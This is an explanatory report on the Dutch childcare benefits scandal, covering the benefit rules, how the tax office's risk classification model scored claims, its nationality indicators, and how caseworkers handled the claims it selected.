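# Why human checks failed in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

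## The benefit, the agency and the people who checked claims

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), the tax authority of the Netherlands wrongly reclaimed childcare benefit from tens of thousands of parents, mostly between 2005 and 2019. Officials demanded back a whole year's benefit, or several years' at once, over faults as small as a missing signature or a late payment to the childcare provider, and treated many parents as fraudsters. Families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The press brought the affair to national attention in 2018, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

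From April 2013 to November 2019, the Benefits office (Toeslagen) used a self-learning risk classification model to help choose which claims its staff should examine. The office, which awarded, paid, checked and reclaimed benefits, was then part of the tax authority and is now a separate service of the Ministry of Finance. The model never decided whether a parent was entitled to benefit. The State Secretary for Finance, the junior minister responsible, told parliament in December 2021 that the officials who reviewed the selected claims always made that decision (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

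Selection by the model was also only one of several ways parents came to be harmed. Officials selected other claims because the amount was high, because investigators suspected the childcare provider, or because a colleague had put the parent on a list for permanent checking. The Benefits office's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), counts just over 80,000 people whose claims for childcare or rent benefit the model had selected. About 5,500 of them are also recognised victims, meaning parents whom the government's compensation body has accepted as wronged. Those 5,500 cases cannot all be attributed to the model, because the same parent could come under review for more than one reason.

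### What the benefit pays, and when

Parents in the Netherlands pay for childcare by the hour, and the state refunds part of the bill. To qualify, a parent must live legally in the country, work or study, and use a registered provider (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). About 583,000 households received the benefit around 2020, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch privacy regulator, the Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP). Because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the country lawfully, the Benefits office had a legitimate reason, unrelated to fraud detection, to hold some nationality data.

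The refunded share falls as income rises. Amnesty puts it at up to 96% of costs for low incomes and 33.3% for high ones. Those figures fit the years around 2020, but the rates changed a good deal while the model was running. The lowest rate for a first child was 33.3% until 2012, fell to zero in 2013 and rose to 18% in 2014, according to the decree for 2014 in the official gazette, *Besluit van 15 oktober 2013 tot wijziging van het Besluit kinderopvangtoeslag* (Staatsblad, 2013). In 2020 the lowest rate was again 33.3%, for incomes of €126,832 or more (Staatsblad, 2019), and it is currently 36.5% (Staatsblad, 2025).

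The right amount depends on a family's income over the calendar year, which nobody knows until the year is over, but parents have to pay the childcare provider every month. Staatsblad's *Algemene wet inkomensafhankelijke regelingen* (2005), the benefits act known as Awir, dealt with this through advances. If the office did not expect to settle a claim within eight weeks, it had to advance the parent up to the amount it thought likely. Parents who applied in good time received the money in twelve equal instalments, starting in the December before the year began. The office fixed the final amount within eight weeks of the last relevant income tax assessment or, where there was no assessment, before 1 December of the following year. It then paid out the difference or asked for it back.

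Two further provisions of the Awir let mistakes accumulate. An application also counted for later years, so a wrong figure could carry over until the parent or an official noticed it. The office could also reopen a final award for up to five years after the year in question, if new facts came to light or the parent should have known that the amount was too high. A parent might therefore learn of a problem only when it already covered several years. The Data Protection Authority describes the whole system as relying heavily on trust, with payment first and checks afterwards. That was a political choice, and it left the system open to abuse.

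Low-income parents stood to lose most. For example, suppose a couple with a joint income of €20,000 in 2014 had two children in day care, at €10,000 a year each (a round figure that assumes a price below the official hourly maximum). At the rates in the 2014 decree, the state refunded 87.4% of the cost for the first child and 92.9% for the second, a total of €18,030. The couple paid the remaining €1,970, about €164 a month.

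If the couple turn out to have earned €24,000, the rate for the first child drops to 85.0%, the rate for the second stays the same, and they owe €240, which is a nuisance but which they can probably pay. The all-or-nothing rule was a reading of the law by which a small shortfall or a missing document cost a parent the whole year's benefit. Under that rule, if the couple's income was exactly as forecast but they failed to pay €200 of their own share, they owe €18,030. That is nine-tenths of a year's income, and the money has already gone to the day-care centre.

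A couple on €110,000 with the same childcare bill would have received €9,350 and, for the same fault, would have owed all of it back, about 8.5% of their income. The poorer couple's debt is nearly twice as large in euros and more than ten times as large relative to income. Amnesty makes the same point about actual cases, in which parents on low incomes often had to repay more simply because they had received more. This result requires high refunds, late settlement and an all-or-nothing rule together; advance payment alone does not produce it, as the €240 bill shows.

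### From application to court

The Benefits office did nearly all the work on a claim itself. Its computer system calculated the benefit, and its caseworkers (*behandelaars*) reviewed the claims that came up for a manual check. A separate fraud team handled tips. The collection department recovered debts. Parents who disagreed with a decision had to object first to the office that had made it. The table shows who handled a claim at each stage and where a person could have stopped an error.

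| Step | What happened | Who could have stopped an error |
|---|---|---|
| Application or change | The parent reported income, childcare hours and provider | The parent, and the partner who signed too |
| Draft decision | The computer system calculated the year's benefit and showed the draft on an online portal | The parent; no official looked at it |
| Monthly selection | The office ran the model over the drafts and added claims from other routes | Analysts and managers, who chose the selection criteria but did not judge single claims |
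| Automatic payment (claims not selected) | The system turned the draft into a formal decision | Nobody |
| Manual review (selected claims) | A caseworker checked the claim, then approved, changed or stopped it | The caseworker |
| Provisional award | The office paid the advance month by month and could revise it | The parent, by reporting a change; a caseworker, by revising the award |
| Final award | The office fixed the amount after the year and reclaimed any excess | An official, if the office checked that year again |
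| Objection | The parent asked the office to reconsider | The official who handled the objection |
| Court | The parent appealed to a district court and then to the Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases | The judges |

The selection took place once a month, just before payment. The office sent caseworkers the drafts with the highest risk of error, and only as many as they had time to review, according to an earlier letter to parliament from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), dated 26 November. A second, automatic filter then removed some claims so that a review would not interfere with other work, such as an objection already under way. The office did not use the model for checks after the end of the year.

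Claims also reached the caseworkers in other ways, which the State Secretary listed in the December letter. One procedure, "high benefit, high risk", selected every childcare claim above a certain yearly amount. Themed checks covered groups such as people who had moved in with a partner without changing their claim. The CAF, a tax authority team that investigated suspected organisers of fraud and the parents linked to them, could prompt a review of all the parents who used a particular childcare provider, without using the model. The fraud team kept a watch list, and every new claim or change from people on it went to manual review, often for years. A caseworker could do much the same by putting an exception flag (*afwijkend behandelen*) on a parent's file.

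The effect of selection on a family depended on the kind of claim. Amnesty writes that payments were suspended immediately. The State Secretary's account is narrower and probably closer to the procedure on paper. In that account, a new applicant received nothing until the review ended, sometimes for several months, while a parent with a running claim kept receiving the old amount and waited only for the increase. A delay that long could cause money trouble for a new applicant with a day-care bill, even if the caseworker found nothing wrong.

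During the review, a caseworker might only compare the data on file, or might phone the parent, write to ask for evidence or invite the parent to the counter. As a safeguard, the Awir required the office to send a parent who did not answer in time a reminder with a new deadline before it set the amount on its own authority.

The director of the Benefits office told the Data Protection Authority that the model was meant to catch mistakes at the advance stage, so that parents would not face large repayments after the year ended. The State Secretary conceded that the checks themselves often led to large repayment demands, because a small mistake could have serious consequences when the law was applied strictly.

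On the ordinary path, the caseworker was the first official to look at an individual claim, and often the last, because any further review depended on the parent taking action and few did. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* reports that the model selected almost 93,000 claims, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. Caseworkers lowered or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. Parents and tenants lodged 3,700 objections, roughly six for every hundred claims lowered or stopped, and 334 appeals to a court.

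### Some terms

*Risk selection* means ranking cases by their estimated chance of error, so that limited staff can check the likeliest ones first. In an *automated decision*, a system fixes the outcome with no person involved. The glossary in *Xenophobic Machines* also describes semi-automated systems, in which software picks cases or suggests outcomes and a human decides. The risk classification model belongs in this class. The Benefits office's fully automated decisions paid claims as submitted, so the danger did not lie there. The model took claims out of this automatic process and sent them to a person.

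A *training example* is a past case with a known verdict, which a self-learning program uses to work out what to look for. Here the examples were earlier claims that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and the program gave a new claim a higher risk score the more it resembled the incorrect ones. Caseworkers had reached these verdicts under the rules of the time. A claim marked incorrect might have involved an invented child, or a real child and a lost receipt.

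A *false positive* is a sound claim that the model ranks as risky. If caseworkers lowered or stopped 60 to 70% of the selected claims, at most 30 to 40% were false positives by the office's own standard. But that standard was itself in dispute. Under it, a parent with real childcare costs but an incomplete file counted as a success for the model. The 2024 study expressly did not assess whether the model had selected the right people, so these percentages are weak evidence of its accuracy.

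A *proxy* is a characteristic that looks neutral but correlates with a legally protected one. Amnesty's example is the postcode, which can stand in for nationality or ethnicity. Nationality can therefore still affect a model's scores after being deleted from the model.

### Main events, 2005–2026

- **September 2005.** The Awir takes effect, and the Benefits office begins to carry it out.
- **2011.** The office starts to put more weight on fighting fraud, partly because of political choices.
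- **2013.** News breaks of a gang that had collected benefits in the names of Bulgarians briefly registered at Dutch addresses. The office brings the risk classification model into use in April, and the tax authority sets up the CAF.
- **August 2017.** The National Ombudsman criticises the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families in one CAF investigation.
- **September 2018.** Reports by the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw* make the affair widely known.
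- **October 2019.** The Council of State abandons its support for the all-or-nothing rule.
- **November 2019.** The Benefits office stops running the model, because it needs the caseworkers for a backlog of objections and complaints.
- **February 2020.** The tax authority switches off the FSV, its register of fraud signals.
- **July 2020.** The management of the Benefits office ends the model for good. The Data Protection Authority finds that its use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.
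- **Late 2020.** Parliament amends the Awir, in a law that the Staatsblad (2020) prints. The Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2020), the explanatory memorandum to the bill, lists proportionate awards and the moderation of reclaims among its measures.
- **December 2020.** A parliamentary committee publishes *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice").
- **January 2021.** The cabinet resigns.
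- **December 2021.** The Data Protection Authority fines the tax authority.
- **February 2024.** The parliamentary inquiry into thirty years of fraud policy (PEFD) publishes *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law").
- **December 2024.** The Benefits office's study of manual reviews after selection by the model appears.
- **February 2026.** The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026) reports that the compensation body has finished the last full assessments of parents' cases, while others are still waiting for a settlement of their additional losses.

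## How the risk model scored claims, 2013–2019

Officials at the Benefits office drew up points systems for risky claims before they had a self-learning model. The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of the parliamentary inquiry, reproduces part of a July 2010 memo with an example for large claims. The memo proposed 10 points for an applicant with a foreign nationality and 30 for a Nigerian or Dominican one. A single parent got 5 points, and anyone with assets lost 50. Officials pick the numbers in a list like this, but in the 2013 risk classification model, software calculated them from past cases, using characteristics that officials chose.

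In 2012 the office invited three consultancies to present ideas for checking claims before payment and chose Deloitte, which set out its approach on 12 April 2013. Managers agreed to a pilot four days later. On 21 April the television programme *Brandpunt* reported on the Bulgarian benefit fraud, and on 25 April the head of the tax authority, the director of the Benefits office and a team leader decided to speed up the work. Staff developed the model, tested it and put it into use between 27 and 30 April, the long weekend of King Willem-Alexander's inauguration. The team leader, Paul Veringmeier, told the inquiry that nobody wrote a functional design.

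According to the Tweede Kamer, the model was meant to find the risk of error, but officials using it confused this with the risk of fraud. The model's training examples did not distinguish error from fraud, since they recorded only whether a claim had turned out correct or incorrect.

### From draft decision to risk score

Every month the office loaded the draft decisions into the model, separately for rent and childcare benefit, and added the other data the indicators required. The Ministerie van Financiën's privacy assessment of the model, *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling* (2021), lists the population register, wage data, the child benefit agency, the register of childcare providers and a file of people behind on their health insurance premiums.

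The ministry's list *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen* shows that the office used 42 indicators for childcare benefit at one time or another between 2014 and 2019. Eleven were in use in all six years. These included whether the parent had a partner, how much benefit debt was outstanding, how far back the claim was dated, whether the parent had stopped paying health insurance premiums, and how many hours a month the parent who worked less would have to work to justify the childcare. The office used others only in some years, such as the parent's age, the number of house moves and whether the parent was on social assistance.

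Enforcement staff and caseworkers proposed the indicators in brainstorming sessions. Software written in the statistics package SAS then compared the indicators with past claims whose outcome was known, to determine which ones distinguished correct from incorrect claims, at what value the difference appeared and how much weight each should get. In November 2021, the State Secretary for Finance gave the example of distance between home and childcare. If errors had been more common when the distance was large, the software might set a cut-off at 10 kilometres and raise the score of every claim above it.

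The more clearly a value separated correct from incorrect past claims, the more it counted. Values typical of correct claims lowered the score. The State Secretary wrote that a small parental contribution to the childcare bill often weighed heavily because staff had found more errors among parents who paid little. But the law sets a small contribution for parents on low incomes, so this indicator partly measured poverty.

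The software also weighed the indicators together. For example, two people registered at one address may be a parent and a child or two adults without children, so the number of registrations was informative only alongside the number of children. If staff removed one indicator, the weights of related ones changed. The State Secretary for Finance told parliament in a December 2021 letter that she therefore could not state the effect of any single indicator on the score. She also acknowledged that the method relied on correlation, and that nobody had first established whether an indicator had any causal link with errors.

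The result was a scorecard, a table that assigned points to each value of each indicator. The office used it to give every claim a risk score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2.

### An invented example

The scorecard below is invented, including its points. It uses five characteristics that the real model also used at some time.

| Indicator | Value | Points (invented) |
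|---|---|---|
| Household income | under €20,000 | 20 |
| | €20,000 to €50,000 | 0 |
| | over €50,000 | −10 |
| Partner | no | 10 |
| | yes | 0 |
| Working hours needed to justify the childcare | over 140 a month | 20 |
| | 140 or fewer | 0 |
| Outstanding benefit debt | yes | 20 |
| | no | −10 |
| Distance from home to childcare | over 10 km | 10 |
| | 10 km or less | 0 |

The example converts a total into a score between 0 and 1 by assuming that a claim with 0 points has odds of 1 to 32 of being incorrect, and that every 10 extra points double those odds. This conversion is invented too, though lenders commonly use one like it. If *P* is the total, the odds are 2^(*P*/10 − 5), and the score is the odds divided by one plus the odds. A claim with 50 points has even odds and a score of 0.50.

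| Claim | Points | Risk score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: single parent, €18,000, 150 hours, benefit debt, 1 km | 20 + 10 + 20 + 20 + 0 = 70 | 0.80 | 1 |
| B: single parent, €18,000, 150 hours, no debt, 12 km | 20 + 10 + 20 − 10 + 10 = 50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| C: couple, €35,000, 60 hours, benefit debt, 12 km | 0 + 0 + 0 + 20 + 10 = 30 | 0.20 | 3 |
| D: couple, €70,000, 60 hours, no debt, 1 km | −10 + 0 + 0 − 10 + 0 = −20 | 0.01 | 4 |

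If caseworkers have time for two claims, they get A and B. The card doesn't show whether either claim is wrong. If parent A paid off the debt, the total would fall to 40 and the score to 0.33, which would still put A second. The ministry's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, from April 2022, similarly concludes that the people the real model selected differed from the average claimant on so many indicators that changing one would probably have left them in the highest-risk group.

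The stated purpose of the debt indicator was to protect parents. An outstanding repayment demand could mean that earlier claims had gone wrong, and an early check might prevent another demand. But under the all-or-nothing rule, a parent could owe such a debt because of one missing document, and the debt then raised the score of their next claim.

### How many claims the office selected

A claim that scored 0.50 might or might not be selected, depending on the other claims' scores and how many caseworkers were free. Some high-scoring claims never reached a caseworker. The office left out claims with an objection under way, claims in which nothing had changed, and claims it had checked recently.

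The sources give different figures for how many claims went to caseworkers each month. The 2020 report by the privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), cites an employee's statement that caseworkers received the 100 claims with the highest scores. It also cites a rule from the office itself, under which caseworkers in principle received all claims scoring above 0.8, topped up with the highest-scoring claims below that. The *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* gives a total of about 26,000 childcare reviews for 2014 to 2019, or about 365 a month over the 71 months in which the model ran.

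So 100 cannot have been the normal number throughout. It may apply only to around April 2019, when the AP interviewed the employee. The State Secretary describes a limit that changed with staffing, which would fit all three figures. Even 365 claims were a tiny part of the office's work, since it processed hundreds of thousands of changes a month across all its benefits. Caseworkers reviewed the extreme end of the ranking, and they saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection.

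### The nationality line on the real scorecard

The AP obtained eight real scorecards, dating from March 2016 to April 2019, and printed one indicator from the card of May 2018:

| Indicator | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| av_nationaliteit | 1, missing or unknown | 8 |
| | 0 | −1 |

The regulator did not explain what 1 and 0 stood for, but the ministry's later documents show that 1 meant Dutch and 0 meant not Dutch. The *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen* describes this indicator as showing whether the applicant has Dutch nationality. The *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* gives its average over all childcare claimants as 96%. The average of ones and zeros is the share of ones, and 96% is the share of Dutch citizens.

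Under that coding, a Dutch citizen got 8 points and a foreign parent −1. Both the director of the Benefits office and the State Secretary have said that lacking Dutch nationality raised the risk, so more points probably meant lower risk, as they usually do on a lender's scorecard. The office would then have converted a low total into a high risk score. It had to convert the totals somehow, because whole numbers like 8 and −1 do not add up to a score between 0 and 1.

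The AP writes only that the total served as the risk score, so it is an inference that more points meant higher risk. If they did, the model treated Dutch citizens as the riskier group in May 2018, which contradicts the office's own account. Either way, the nine-point gap is not enough to calculate how many foreign parents were selected because of the indicator. That would also require the rest of the card and the other claimants' scores from the same month.

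### Where the examples came from

The software set its weights by learning from past claims. The Ministerie van Financiën calls these training cases the backbone of the model and lists five internal sources for them: a spreadsheet, a project called GreenLane, work orders in the benefits system, the teams for intensive supervision, and a source named DTCheck. For each source, staff set rules for which outcomes counted as "good" and which as "wrong". They then reconstructed what the office had known about each claim at the time, a step they called time travel, so that the software could compare old and new claims on the same indicators.

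At the start, in 2013, most examples came from claims that caseworkers had already reviewed by hand. Some came from the predecessor of the FSV (the register of fraud signals), after staff had checked and corrected the claims. Later the office added the outcomes of claims that the model had selected and the outcomes for people on the fraud team's watch list. Some examples came from claims picked at random, but the State Secretary's letters do not give the number.

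The model could learn from the office's own mistakes, and much of this process is documented. The State Secretary wrote that claims reviewed after selection served as new examples for the model. She also wrote that benefits were "wrongly corrected" when parents did not send papers or the office failed to record them properly. Until October 2019, under the all-or-nothing rule, one missing paper could make the entire claim count as incorrect.

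A valid claim from a parent whose receipts the office had lost could therefore enter the training data as an example of an incorrect claim. This is an inference, and it assumes that staff neither removed such cases from the data nor changed the verdict after a successful objection. The letters describe no such correction, but the ministry has not published a case traced from lost receipts to the training data.

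A hypothetical example shows why this would matter. Suppose caseworkers review 100 claims from parents with irregular jobs and 100 from parents with steady ones, and each group contains 20 real errors. Parents with irregular jobs have to send in more paperwork, so caseworkers mark 15 of their correct claims as incorrect because of lost or late documents, compared with 5 in the other group. The training data then contain 35 claims labelled incorrect for the first group and 25 for the second. The model will treat irregular work as a sign of risk even though both groups made the same number of real errors. Adding randomly chosen claims to the training data would not fix this, because the same caseworkers would judge them by the same rules. It would, however, help the model learn about errors in claims that did not look suspicious, which it learns little about when trained mostly on suspicious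 ones.

Selecting a group more often does not by itself make it look riskier to the model. If caseworkers keep finding nothing wrong, the new examples lower the group's score. According to the State Secretary, this happened with nationality, which lost influence as an indicator over the years as the model received more correct claims from foreign applicants. This feedback could therefore correct a mistaken suspicion about a group, but not what the office itself counted as an incorrect claim. The Tweede Kamer's conclusion that repeated selection of the same groups strengthened a loop of confirmation bias is plausible for claims judged incorrect because papers were missing.

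Either kind of correction also required regular retraining. In a 2016 presentation, which a former manager of the firm supplied to the inquiry, Deloitte warned that the office was not retraining the model regularly and that staff lacked an understanding of risk scores while using them more and more in ad hoc checks. The State Secretary, by contrast, said the model was in constant development. The dates of the AP's eight scorecards suggest something between these two accounts. Four date from 2016, at three-month intervals. After that, the gaps range from five to nine months, if the eight cards are the complete series.

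Accounts of the testing also differ. The State Secretary maintained that in 2013 staff had checked the indicators for statistical links with correct and incorrect claims, and had never used those without predictive value. The Tweede Kamer found that the office had not tested them for validity or reliability. The two may have meant different things by testing. Keeping only the indicators that match earlier verdicts is a test in one sense, but it does not show that the verdicts were right or that the indicators had anything to do with abuse.

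The inquiry could not settle the matter by rerunning the model, because for childcare benefit the ministry supplied scorecard programs but only two training databases, from 2014 and 2019, and no results from the monthly runs. The ministry concedes that the office evaluated the model's technical operation, the reviews and the yield, but until late 2019 gave too little thought to the model's purpose and its output as a whole.

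### Citizenship and the age of the citizen service number

The State Secretary traced the indicator "Dutch citizenship yes/no" to the Bulgarian fraud, which was in the news while staff were building the model, and to their experience that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the forms and made more mistakes. A deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator as early as 2013. After an explanation from the office, the deputy accepted that the rules were not discriminatory in design but said they could be discriminatory in effect.

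The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) found no indicator in the model that took lawful residence into account, so the nationality indicator did not serve to check entitlement. The director of the benefits office told the AP that foreign nationality alone was never enough for a high score, which is how a scorecard with dozens of indicators would work. But it could still push a claim's score over the limit if the score was already close.

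The model did not use dual nationality as an indicator, although accounts of the scandal often say that it did. Its nationality indicator recorded only whether a person had Dutch nationality. Someone with Dutch and Turkish nationality counted as "yes", just like someone with only Dutch nationality, while someone with Swedish and British nationality counted as "no", like anyone else without Dutch nationality. The confusion is understandable because, separately from the model, the office unlawfully kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens in its benefits system, and staff requested them in investigations of suspected organised fraud.

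The tax authority says the citizenship indicator had been in use since 2013. The AP could confirm this only from March 2016, because the tax authority had not documented earlier training of the model. Staff removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, when it no longer helped to predict errors. In the rent model it kept a small predictive value, and it was not used there after April 2019. The indicator was thus removed for statistical reasons, before the AP had ruled on its legality.

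Another indicator, the "age of the citizen service number", came closer to measuring migration. It was the time since the government had activated a person's identification number. According to the privacy assessment, it was used to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* reports a median of 2 years among the childcare claimants whom the model selected, compared with 28 years among all claimants. Because the number's age depends on arrival rather than citizenship, the indicator could also separate Dutch citizens who had recently immigrated from those born in the country. Some people with two nationalities may therefore have scored higher, even though the model had no record of their second nationality.

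The ministry's 2021 letters did not discuss this indicator. The State Secretary for Finance, by then Aukje de Vries, told parliament only in April 2022 that it could be linked to nationality, a day after she informed the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP). The list of childcare indicators shows it in use in two of the six years from 2014 to 2019. Neither her letter nor the attached analysis gives a date for its removal.

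People without Dutch nationality were still overrepresented among the highest scores after the citizenship indicator was removed from the childcare model. Officials examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores for one month in 2019, after the removal, and found that about 21% belonged to people without Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5% among the other claims. Income, single parenthood or other indicators may account for the gap, but the gap does not show that any of them was included as a substitute for citizenship.

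The model probably did not use where a family lived to score claims. The Tweede Kamer names postcode area among the risk indicators, but it is not on the ministry's list for childcare, and according to the 2022 analysis the model had no indicator for place of residence. The 2010 points list did have an indicator for "risky" postcodes, and the inquiry discusses both systems in the same chapter, which may explain the discrepancy.

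### Other uses of the scores and the late privacy assessment

Other teams also used the risk scores. The AP reported in July 2020 that the CAF sometimes requested scores to add to a fraud signal. In December 2021 the State Secretary nevertheless told parliament that CAF investigations had not used the model, a statement he corrected in April 2022.

The ministry then hired the consultancy PwC to find out where the scores had been used. PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) drew on about 2,000 documents and conversations with more than 50 employees. The researchers examined 79 preliminary analyses that the office's screening team had made of suspected organised fraud from 2016 to 2019. The team had used risk scores in 41 of these, covering more than 9,000 people. In three, concerning 139 people, the scores contributed to the decision to open a CAF investigation.

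The office also used scores to help select addresses for joint inspections with other public bodies. It took part in 73 such projects and used scores in ten, for 107 addresses. A high score was the only reason for selecting 56 of these addresses. The partners did not receive the scores. According to the Tweede Kamer, the office gave them a reason such as "risk childcare benefit", from which they would have learned little about how strong the suspicion was.

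PwC found one further use in a case about terrorist financing, and four pilots that the office never made permanent. One pilot, Green Lane, tested whether the office could safely approve all low-scoring claims without examining them. Staff also passed on scores when colleagues asked, without recording it. Employees said they had refused requests from outside the office, but PwC did not search individual mailboxes and could not establish the full extent of the sharing.

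It is less clear whether the scores reached SyRI, a government system that linked data to detect possible fraud. The Tweede Kamer reports that a January 2018 memo records an agreement to add two indicators based on the office's scores. PwC found no systematic use of the scores in SyRI. The agreement may never have been carried out, or evidence that the scores were used may be gone.

After the last monthly selection in late 2019, the office kept using the old scores to choose addresses until mid-July 2020. That month its management shut the model down permanently because the model did not comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European privacy law that had applied since May 2018. The office had not adequately described the privacy risks or the measures against them.

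No one had made a privacy assessment in 2013 either. Deloitte assumed that this was the office's responsibility. Veringmeier told the inquiry that such assessments were not yet customary, and that the office considered the use lawful because it already held the data and had only moved the check earlier. Management adopted an assessment in March 2021, eight months after the shutdown. In it, the Ministerie van Financiën lists the presumption of innocence among the rights the process affected. The ministry also notes that the prepared data still included citizenship, although the model no longer used it, and schedules its removal for the second quarter of 2021. The separate check on high childcare claims continued to use the model's data preparation until January 2022.

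## What caseworkers saw and did with selected claims

Caseworkers in the Benefits office's intensive supervision teams reviewed the claims that the risk model ranked highest each month. The caseworkers, not the model, made the decisions about benefits, but within narrow limits. They could choose whether to phone a parent, which papers to ask for and whether to mark the file for future checks. They had little say over how much money a parent would lose for a fault in a claim, because the all-or-nothing rule set the amount.

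### From selection to decision

An invented example shows the steps the office followed. A mother receives €700 a month for 80 hours of childcare. In March she reports that she needs 140 hours because she has found a full-time job. The computer system drafts a new award of €1,225 a month, the model gives the draft a high score, and the office holds it back. She continues to receive €700 a month while her day-care bill rises by 75%.

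Amnesty International claims that selection immediately suspended payments, citing a passage in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. In that passage, the tax authority says a review could delay the draft decision and therefore payment of the "(new) benefit amount", which fits the government's account that payments of the old amount continued. But the government was less exact in April 2022, when the Staatssecretaris van Financiën told parliament that, in short, the office postponed payment of the benefits concerned until a caseworker had dealt with the case.

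However, an ongoing payment could stop later in the review, before the caseworker had reached a decision, and a parent whose payment stopped then would have had good reason to call it a suspension.

The caseworker opened the mother's file in the benefits system, which showed the details of her claim and her nationality. If the data on file were enough to decide, the caseworker could approve the change without contacting her, and the office paid the new amount with any arrears. More often the caseworker sent a question letter asking for evidence, such as the contract with the day-care centre or proof that she had paid her own share of the bill. The mother had four weeks to answer.

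If she did not answer, or sent only some of the papers, the law required the office to send her a reminder, and it could stop her benefit only after the reminder's deadline had passed. In a number of work processes, however, staff stopped the benefit on the day they sent the reminder, using what the office called a stop-reminder letter (*stop-rappelbrief*).

If the office had followed the order set by law, the mother would have received a question letter on 1 April and a reminder on 29 April, and her €700 would not have stopped before 27 May. Because the office used the stop-reminder letter, the money stopped on 29 April. She could still send the papers by 27 May, but until then she had to pay the whole day-care bill herself. A reminder is meant to help people who missed or misunderstood the first letter, but this one came with the penalty already applied. The office no longer uses this letter.

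Caseworkers had instructions to send reminders. The version history in Belastingdienst/Toeslagen's *Generiek Behandelkader IST-teams* (2017), the supervision teams' work instruction, shows that by August 2015 it described a reminder step for both question letters and counter visits. But files from those years contain few reminders.

### Reviewing without the score or the reason

The caseworker who opened the file did not know the mother's risk score or why the office had selected her. The State Secretary for Finance confirmed this in November 2021 and added that caseworkers simply checked each claim against the legal requirements.

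Keeping the model's score from caseworkers had some merit. People tend to defer to a computer's estimate when they see it, and a caseworker who has never seen the figure 0.93 cannot use it to settle a doubtful file. Researchers often keep assessors blind for the same reason. If the office had printed the score on every file, critics could fairly have objected that the model was in effect deciding cases.

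The blinding was incomplete, however. Staff on an intensive supervision team could infer from a claim's arrival that a person or system had rated it as risky. Most claims the model selected were reduced or stopped, so anyone who did this work for a few months would have learned to expect a fault. Some staff may also have seen the scores. According to the State Secretary's letter of April 2022, the screening team could pass on its assessments, including scores, to the supervision and fraud teams.

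Amnesty International considers it a serious defect that caseworkers were not given the reasons for a claim's selection. Its *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) calls the model a black box that adapted itself "with no meaningful human oversight". The criticism is strongest when applied to the caseworker's search, because a caseworker who doesn't know why a claim was selected has to check everything the law requires. If the caseworker knows that the distance between home and day care looks odd, they can ask one question, learn that the mother works near the day-care centre, and close the file.

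The more items a caseworker checks, the more likely they are to find a defect, even in an honest parent's file. Suppose such a file has ten items to check, each with a 5% chance of a defect, such as a missing signature or an invoice that is a few euros out. Checking one item would turn up a defect in 5% of these files. Checking all ten would turn up at least one in about 40% of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰), if the defects are independent. These figures are invented, but checking more items would raise the chance of finding a defect at other error rates too.

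Because caseworkers were not told why a claim had been selected, they could not tell the parent what had raised the suspicion, so the parent could not answer it. They also could not tell the analysts that a particular indicator kept flagging sound claims. Only the verdict on the claim went back into the model. In her 2021 letter, the State Secretary listed better feedback between data specialists and caseworkers as one of the lessons for future models.

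The office probably could not have supplied a useful reason, though. Many of the model's indicators described the parent rather than a possible fault in the claim. A note reading "single, low income, several children" would have given the caseworker nothing to check, and it might have encouraged prejudice. An accurate explanation of a high score would often have been that the claim resembled earlier incorrect ones in many small ways. From 2020, staff designed a possible successor using signs that a caseworker could investigate, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession. They also planned for the caseworker to know why a claim had been selected and to tell the claimant.

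It was sensible to hide the risk score from caseworkers, but there should have been a reason behind the score that they could check. How much harm this did depended on how much parents had to repay when a caseworker found an error. If they had owed only the money overpaid, an open-ended search would have led to many small corrections. Under the all-or-nothing rule, each extra item a caseworker checked gave a parent another chance to lose the whole allowance.

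### What 2,400 files show

The best evidence of what caseworkers did comes from the Benefits office's own December 2024 study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*. It examined whether caseworkers had treated claims selected by the model more harshly than claims selected in other ways, and whether their review had led to disadvantages later.

They drew 2,400 files, half for childcare benefit and half for rent benefit. For each benefit, 600 files came from the model and 600 from another selection route. Each set of 600 contained 100 files for each of these groups:

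- claims that the caseworker stopped;
- claims that the caseworker cut by at least the average reclaim (45% for childcare, 42.5% for rent);
- claims that the caseworker cut by less than that;
- claims that stayed the same;
- claims that the caseworker raised;
- claims from people whom the government has since recognised as victims.

The researchers took equal numbers of claims from each year for the model and the comparison routes, so that changes in the guidelines would not distort the result. Caseworkers who had never handled claims from the model read the files and recorded each step, with instructions not to judge whether it was right. The researchers had decided beforehand which steps counted in a claimant's favour, such as a phone call, and which counted against, such as a missing reminder.

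Two professors, the social psychologist Rick van Baaren and the statistician Peter van der Heijden, supervised the work from January 2024. They chaired the meetings, helped with the design and interpretation, and endorsed the report. Their supervision was a real check on the method, but they were partly assessing their own work, and only the office's staff read the files.

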